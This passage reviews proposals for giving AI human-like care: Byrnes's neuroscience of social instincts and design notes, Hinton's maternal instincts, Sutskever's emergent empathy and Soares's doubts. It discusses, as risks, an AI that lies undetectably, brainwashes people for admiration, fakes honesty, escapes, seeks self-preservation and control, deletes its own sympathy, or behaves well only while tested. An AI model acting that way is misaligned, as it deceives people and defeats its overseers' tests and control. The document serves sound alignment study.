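Byrnes says his confidence falls as the theory becomes more specific. He is very sure of the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about his account of how attention isolates another person's feeling. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative, and oversimplified at best.

In the 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says neuroscience research supports several components of his proposal, including visual detectors in the superior colliculus (a part of the brainstem), supervised learning in the amygdala, and control of attention and learning rates by the brainstem. Evidence for these components does not show that they work together as he describes. Nobody has located the person flag or the friend-or-enemy signal. Byrnes guesses that both are in the hypothalamus. To locate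 the flag, he suggests finding a face detector in the brainstem and studying each group of neurons it connects to.

Experiments on rats are consistent with part of the theory. In one that Byrnes cites, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In another, rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. But he concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain both results. Rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find the sound rewarding. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to make a rat they hate suffer, although the circuit's negative setting would predict that they do.

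*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that people may need no such special circuit. In this view, people constantly simulate one another to get along, and the simulation already brings a weak drive to give others what they want. AI might therefore become partly caring as it got better at simulating people. The evidence on psychopathy is a problem for this idea, since people with the diagnosis can usually understand others when asked to, yet often treat them badly. Defenders could reply that psychopathic people seldom simulate others unprompted, as Drayton's experiment with dots suggests.

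### A reader's counterexamples

A commenter on *Social drives 1* liked the theory but raised several cases that don't seem to fit it. People envy a friend who wins an award, although friends' happiness is supposed to be rewarding. They also feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover, and they feel compassion for enemies. The commenter cited a People on War survey in Afghanistan, in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not.

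Byrnes replied that envy is a form of craving and not specifically social. Seeing Sally drink juice reminds a child of the juice he can't have, just as an empty lunch bag would during a juice shortage. People can feel guilty even when they are sure nobody will find out, because they still react as if somebody might. He thinks the friend-or-enemy signal can flip within a second or two, depending on what you notice about someone, so you can condemn Genghis Khan in the first half of a sentence and admire him in the second.

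The commenter found these answers sensible but complained that Byrnes seemed to keep "adding more gears." The commenter also proposed experiments, one of which would measure tiny movements of the brow and cheek while people read alternating prompts to admire and condemn the same person. If people can't see someone as a friend and an enemy at once, the two expressions should alternate instead of mixing. Byrnes doubted that this would settle anything, since a participant's mind might wander, or two quick reactions might look simultaneous. He admitted that he could explain almost any result, and that much of his earlier reply was low-confidence brainstorming.

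That is candid, but it means the theory currently predicts little about behaviour. If the friend-or-enemy signal can change faster than anyone can measure it, the theory is consistent with both compassion for an enemy and pleasure at his injury. The survey is also limited because respondents only said what they would do, and they may have been following a moral or religious rule. Tracing the neurons would be a better test, and Byrnes favours that kind of work.

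### What Byrnes would build

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks how to turn the theory into a design. He imagines that a team has built a brain-like AGI, found that it lies and cheats without caring about anyone, and asked him what reward function to use instead.

Programmers could leave out schadenfreude and provocation by keeping the friend-or-enemy signal permanently positive. Such an AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But Byrnes notes that the circuit interprets other people's feelings using the AI's own, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. The AI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

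The design would then need three things:

- **Labelled concepts of emotion.** The AI could have humanlike emotions and learn from them, as people do. Alternatively, it could watch many videos of people and form its own concepts, which programmers would find inside the network and label. Byrnes leans towards the second method. Sofroniew's emotion vectors suggest that something like it is possible in a language model, though he is planning for a different kind of system.
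- **Attention to people.** Programmers would add detectors for human faces and speech, and would probably make it rewarding to pay attention to people at all.
- **Experience.** Videos could train sympathy, but they couldn't train approval, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. For that it would have to talk to real people who react to what it does.

The detectors would also have to respond to the right beings. If they missed some people, the AI might treat those people as humans treat bacteria. If they responded to teddy bears, the AI might spend resources that people needed on the bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people only and leave the protection of animals to people's own wishes. Animals would then have no protection whenever their suffering was useful to people.

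Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very capable AI even if it extended to everyone. An agent that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap them to tables and keep them on heroin drips. Everyone would seem very pleased, so the reward under the formula would be enormous. Byrnes relies on approval reward to prevent this, because it can teach the agent to respect what people actually want.

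However, approval may work only among equals. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. An AI far cleverer than everyone around it could tell lies that nobody would detect, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. He presents this worry as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, and that nobody tries to brainwash the cartoon character whose opinion they imagine. The pessimist answers that people tend to go wrong when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. Byrnes comes to think that pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires it in the right way.

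Byrnes describes two ways of coming to take pride in something. A child might become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because older children admire this, or because she loves the films. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI. If it learns honesty in order to please people, it may learn only to *seem* honest, as the models that Ibrahim's team trained for warmth learned to seem well-meaning. If it hates being confused and enjoys understanding things, it may come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. His favourite plan is therefore a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it concluded. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

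Readers disagree about how much of this is necessary. One commenter on *6 reasons* suggested that approval reward might provide most of what a safe AI needs. Byrnes replied that he has "strong concerns" that it won't work in an AGI, though he can't prove it. A commenter on the 2026 notes proposed instead making AI so risk-averse that it would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes objected that such an AI might offer plans that merely sound good, or might decide that it would be safer if it escaped. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets, though it acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out.

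### Would the drive survive?

A sympathy drive that works on the first day could fail as the AI learns. Suppose the AI learns to recognise distress from faces and voices, and later deals with people who communicate only through text. If its programmers keep training it to match the original signals, it may conclude that smiling faces are what matters. If they stop training it, it may not recognise distress in someone whose face it can't see. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explores this dilemma but offers no neat solution. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes leans towards continuing the training, because human values also keep changing with experience. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect whatever it cared about most.

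An AI that could rewrite its own program could ignore others' feelings more completely than any person can, by setting the importance of everyone's feelings to 0. In a footnote, Byrnes says he thinks his designs would survive this kind of self-alteration if they work at all, but that he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

His own theory suggests that the answer depends on whether the AI has learned something closer to empathic concern or to personal distress. If it wants people to be well, it will foresee that deleting its sympathy would leave them in pain with one fewer helper, and it will refuse. If it only wants its own displeasure to end, it has good reason to delete its sympathy. Researchers could tell these motives apart in a small simulation by letting the agent change its own settings, without penalty, while someone nearby still needed help.

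## Hinton's maternal instincts, Sutskever's emergent empathy and Soares's objection

Byrnes has tried to work out how the brain makes people care about each other. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, who are better known, have made broader proposals about AI that is more capable than people. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants such AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks empathy may emerge from the way a mind models others. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already argued in 2022 that an AI would probably not develop human kindness, and might not keep it if it did.

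### A mother controlled by her baby

In August 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed building AI with maternal instincts. He expects any AI that pursues goals to try to stay alive and gain control, because both help with almost any other goal. Companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but he thinks a much cleverer system would find ways around that. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Egan quotes him in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build an AI with maternal instincts.

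In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) interviewed Hinton about how evolution made mothers care. He said a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones affect her, she finds being nice to the baby rewarding, and she genuinely cares about it. He wants an AI to care more about people than about itself, which means a *w* above 1. He also expects that some AI systems will go wrong and that only other AI systems that care about people could restrain them.

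Hinton still has no method for giving AI maternal instincts. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he told an audience in Toronto that the idea was "the best I can do here, so far." He repeated it in October 2026 at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that it remains theoretical.

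Hinton's use of "control" is also misleading. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't refuse a vaccination or choose where the family lives. Even if the AI worked as he hopes, people might be safe but have very little say in how they live.

### Replies from Li and LeCun

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar objection. She told CNN that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she still described AI as a tool a year later.

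If AI remains a tool, people don't need it to have maternal instincts. If it becomes much cleverer than people and has its own goals, Li's principle doesn't explain how people would keep their agency. But Hinton's plan needs the concern for agency that Li emphasizes. Good parents want their children to grow up and make their own decisions, so a caring AI would have to value people's freedom as well as their safety.

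Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with Hinton and called the idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years," according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. In LeCun's design, engineers build the system so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. LeCun (2024) had presented this approach in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. According to illuminem, his guardrails include submission to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over.

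The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, because Hinton expects submission to fail. LeCun's guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. Suppose a user orders an AI to do something that benefits the user by 5 units and harms a stranger by 8. Submission requires the AI to obey, but empathy that counts both people equally requires it to refuse. If empathy takes priority, the AI will sometimes disobey people, as the mother in Hinton's analogy would; otherwise the stranger depends on the user's goodwill.

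### How mammals come to care for their young

Biologists understand parental care best in animals such as rats and sheep. In rats, the hormones of pregnancy and birth act on part of the hypothalamus and make a mother eager to gather and nurse her pups. A female who has never given birth usually avoids pups at first, but often starts caring for them after living with them for about a week, so contact can produce some of the same behaviour without the hormones of pregnancy.

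Rat mothers generally accept other mothers' pups, but a ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of giving birth and butts away other lambs that try to suckle.

Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, questions whether people have a "maternal instinct" at all. TechCentral.ie adds that the concept is culturally loaded and doesn't fit the varied ways people experience birth and care for children. These criticisms apply to Hinton's name for the idea more than to the idea itself, since a devoted father or adoptive parent would illustrate it just as well. But if devotion develops partly through contact with the child, developers would have to get the AI's experiences right as well as its initial drives.

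Selectivity is a more serious problem. A mother may do almost anything for her own baby at the expense of other people's babies, much as Batson's participants moved Sheri ahead of needier children. An AI with that kind of devotion to one company's customers could be dangerous to everyone else. Parental care is therefore a poor model for the AI Hinton wants, which would protect humanity as a whole.

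Only one of the features of motherhood that Hinton lists, caring about the baby's welfare, gives a mother a reason to help a baby who is ill but silent. Hating the sound of crying is closer to personal distress, which she could relieve with earplugs without helping the baby.

The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that developers could copy any of this because, as TechCentral.ie summarises his objection, maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. He may be right that a computer can't feel what a mother feels, but it might still act as she does, depending on what the chemistry contributes. If hormones mainly make the baby's needs count for more in her decisions, a program could do the same by giving those needs a numerical weight, as Yoshida and Man's simulated agents did. Nobody knows whether that would work in an AI with far more ways to act than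 those agents had.

### Sutskever's argument from shared circuits

Sutskever now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) says has raised $3 billion but disclosed little about its work. In that interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically." Sentient beings are those that can have experiences, such as pleasure and pain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

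- People model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, because this is the most efficient method.
- Empathy emerges from this sharing, and it extends to animals to some degree.
- A sufficiently advanced AI will itself be sentient.
- It may therefore be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans.

The blog post *We are nowhere near AGI. That's bad* interprets this as a prediction that AI *will* care about sentient beings as it becomes more intelligent. But Sutskever told Patel that developers would still have to achieve this, and he offered it as one idea for a short list that companies could consult.

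Even the cautious version assumes that shared circuits would be efficient for an AI too, and that sharing them would make it care about others instead of only helping it predict them. It also assumes that the AI would be sentient and would recognise people as beings of the same kind. Hinton believes that AI systems are already conscious, but many people dispute this.

Later in the interview, Sutskever weakened his own argument by saying he finds it mysterious how evolution made people want others to think well of them. This is part of the puzzle that Byrnes's theory is meant to solve. Sutskever had wondered whether evolution simply rewards activity at a fixed location in the brain, but he rejected this because children who have half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the other half. If the desire for approval needs a special mechanism that nobody has identified, concern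 for others may need one too.

### Soares's four steps

Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, was answering people who hoped that an AI would become kind if it grew up among other agents and its training rewarded it for treating them well. He gave four reasons to doubt this:

1. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by helping them form alliances. Other traits could do the same job, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read.
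2. Human kindness depends on many details, including how long people stay patient and what kinds of cheating they notice. A mind with different details might turn on people in circumstances that would not corrupt a human.
3. Empathy may depend on people using the same mental machinery for themselves and others. An AI may have no such overlap, and nothing in it may correspond closely to pain.
4. An AI that examines its own motives may discard its kindness.

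The first two steps are a convincing reason not to expect kindness by accident, but they are less convincing when developers deliberately try to produce it. One commenter agreed that repeating evolution's search would be hopeless, but pointed out that engineers can study the human mind that evolution already produced. Byrnes made a similar point in his reply, but he called exactly copying human social drives "almost definitely a very bad plan."

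The second step also depends on how accurate the copy has to be. If kindness depended on ten details, and developers had an 80% chance of getting each one right, they would get all ten right only about 11% of the time. But people differ greatly in patience and suspicion and can still be kind, so a mistake in one detail need not prevent kindness.

Soares's argument also leaves room for an AI that cares only slightly about people. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes a later debate in which the researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI might plausibly be somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. A small *w* could matter a great deal when the AI gives up little by being kind. Suppose *w* is 0.001, people's survival is worth a million units to them, and leaving them alone reduces the AI's payoff by 100. The AI spares them, because it values their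 survival at 1,000. But it would destroy a home worth 50,000 units to a family to gain the same 100, because it values the family's loss at only 50. People who feel some sympathy for chickens and still eat them make a similar choice.

### Does shared machinery lead to concern?

Soares and Sutskever agree that people probably use the same machinery to model themselves and others, but they disagree about whether an AI would. Soares argues that reusing that machinery works for people because they are so similar to one another.

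Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mind needs 100 units of capacity to model itself and another 100 to model its neighbour. If the two models can share 90% of their content, the total falls from 200 units to 110. If they can share only 5%, the total is still 195, and the saving might not be worth the mistakes that sharing causes. An AI that runs as thousands of copies and never gets hungry or tired might gain little by using itself as a model for people.

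Today's language models are a partial exception, because they learn from human writing and may use what they have learned about people to represent themselves. Sofroniew's team found some overlap of this kind in Claude, although Claude still kept the two speakers' emotions apart. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* expected AI research to lead to some of the same design choices found in humans, partly because machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts. This is plausible for systems like Claude, but may not apply to a future AI that learns mainly from its own experience.

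Even if the circuits are shared, Sutskever still has to explain why sharing them leads to concern. An AI might use a shared circuit to predict that a person is in pain without having any reason to relieve it. Byrnes's example of Joe's cookies shows how an agent could stop finding another's good fortune rewarding while still understanding it. Sutskever's own example of animals suggests that concern requires something else. People can imagine a pig's fear well enough to pity it, yet many give its welfare little weight when they choose what to eat.

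Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on shared machinery. A mother may care for her newborn long before she understands what it wants, so Soares's third step barely weakens the proposal. But the proposal requires installing that concern directly, and Hinton doesn't know how to do that.

One commenter complained that the argument over Soares's post had gone as far as it could without experiments. Researchers could begin by training simulated agents with partners that resemble them to different degrees. They could measure how much each agent uses the same internal machinery to represent itself and its partner, and whether it gives up reward to help a partner that can't repay it. If the overlap increased but helping didn't, that would be evidence against Sutskever's second step.

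### People or all sentient beings

Hinton's AI would care mainly about people, while Sutskever's would care about anything sentient. Patel thought Sutskever's approach might be bad for people because Patel expects there to be trillions and eventually quadrillions of AI systems, which would make humans a tiny fraction of sentient beings. Sutskever conceded that sentience might not be the best criterion.

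Suppose there are 8 billion people and one quadrillion sentient AI systems, and a powerful AI tries to maximise their total welfare. It could take 100 units of welfare from every person to give each AI 0.001, because the gain of 1,000 billion units would exceed the loss of 800 billion. It could also increase the total by making more copies of happy programs.

Caring only about humans avoids this but, like Byrnes's design, gives no direct protection to animals, or to AI systems if they can suffer. It also requires a reason to draw the line at humans. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton said at Starmus that people deny chickens rights because they think themselves more intelligent. He questioned whether intelligence should decide who has more rights, since people may soon no longer be the most intelligent beings. A more intelligent AI that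 adopted this attitude would have a reason to disregard people. Sentience is a safer criterion in this respect, because people would remain sentient however intelligent AI became.

Patel's objection is strongest if the AI adds up everyone's welfare and accepts any sacrifice that increases the total. An AI could care about every sentient being and still refuse to ruin one group for the benefit of another, as many people would. Developers could also give each person protections that the interests of AI systems can't outweigh, however many systems there are. They would still have to decide which beings are sentient, and a mistake could lead the AI to ignore real suffering or give enormous weight to programs that feel nothing.

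### Would a caring AI keep caring?

Hinton expects an AI with maternal instincts to keep them even if it can rewrite its own code. He told Zhao that most mothers would refuse to turn off their instincts, because they know it would be bad for their children. As with Byrnes's sympathy drive, this argument holds only if a mother cares about her baby for its own sake and doesn't just want relief from the crying.

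Soares describes how an AI might lose its concern without wanting to become cruel. Suppose it notices that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone, or by deciding that the kindness was a quirk and removing it. Soares thinks small differences in how an AI reasons about such conflicts could lead to very different results.

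But reflection can also make an agent kinder. Soares gives the example of a person who enjoys being snide about a rival group, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops. One commenter argued that an AI that already valued altruism for its own sake, and approved of doing so, would try to avoid changes that removed it. Another asked what standard the AI would use to choose between its ultimate values if those values were in question. Soares doesn't specify one, so he gives a reason to worry about reflection but doesn't show that it would usually destroy kindness. The dangerous period may be after an AI has acquired some concern for others but before it endorses that concern.

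Hinton says only that *most* AI mothers would keep their instincts. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of losing their instincts, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would lose them. This is why he needs the other AIs to restrain any that do. But if all 100 were copies of one model, they might share the same flaw and fail together, leaving no caring AI to intervene.

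Another commenter suggested that developers could keep an AI in a secure simulation and prevent it from modifying itself while they tested its concern for others. But the AI might recognise the test and behave better until it was over. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the company's cheating on emissions tests.

Sutskever is also unsure how long concern would last. He told Patel that if the first few very powerful systems cared about sentient life, things could go well "at least for quite some time." He would like to limit the power of the strongest systems but doesn't know how. For the long run, he suggested that people might connect their brains to AI so that they understand what it understands, though he said he didn't like this solution.
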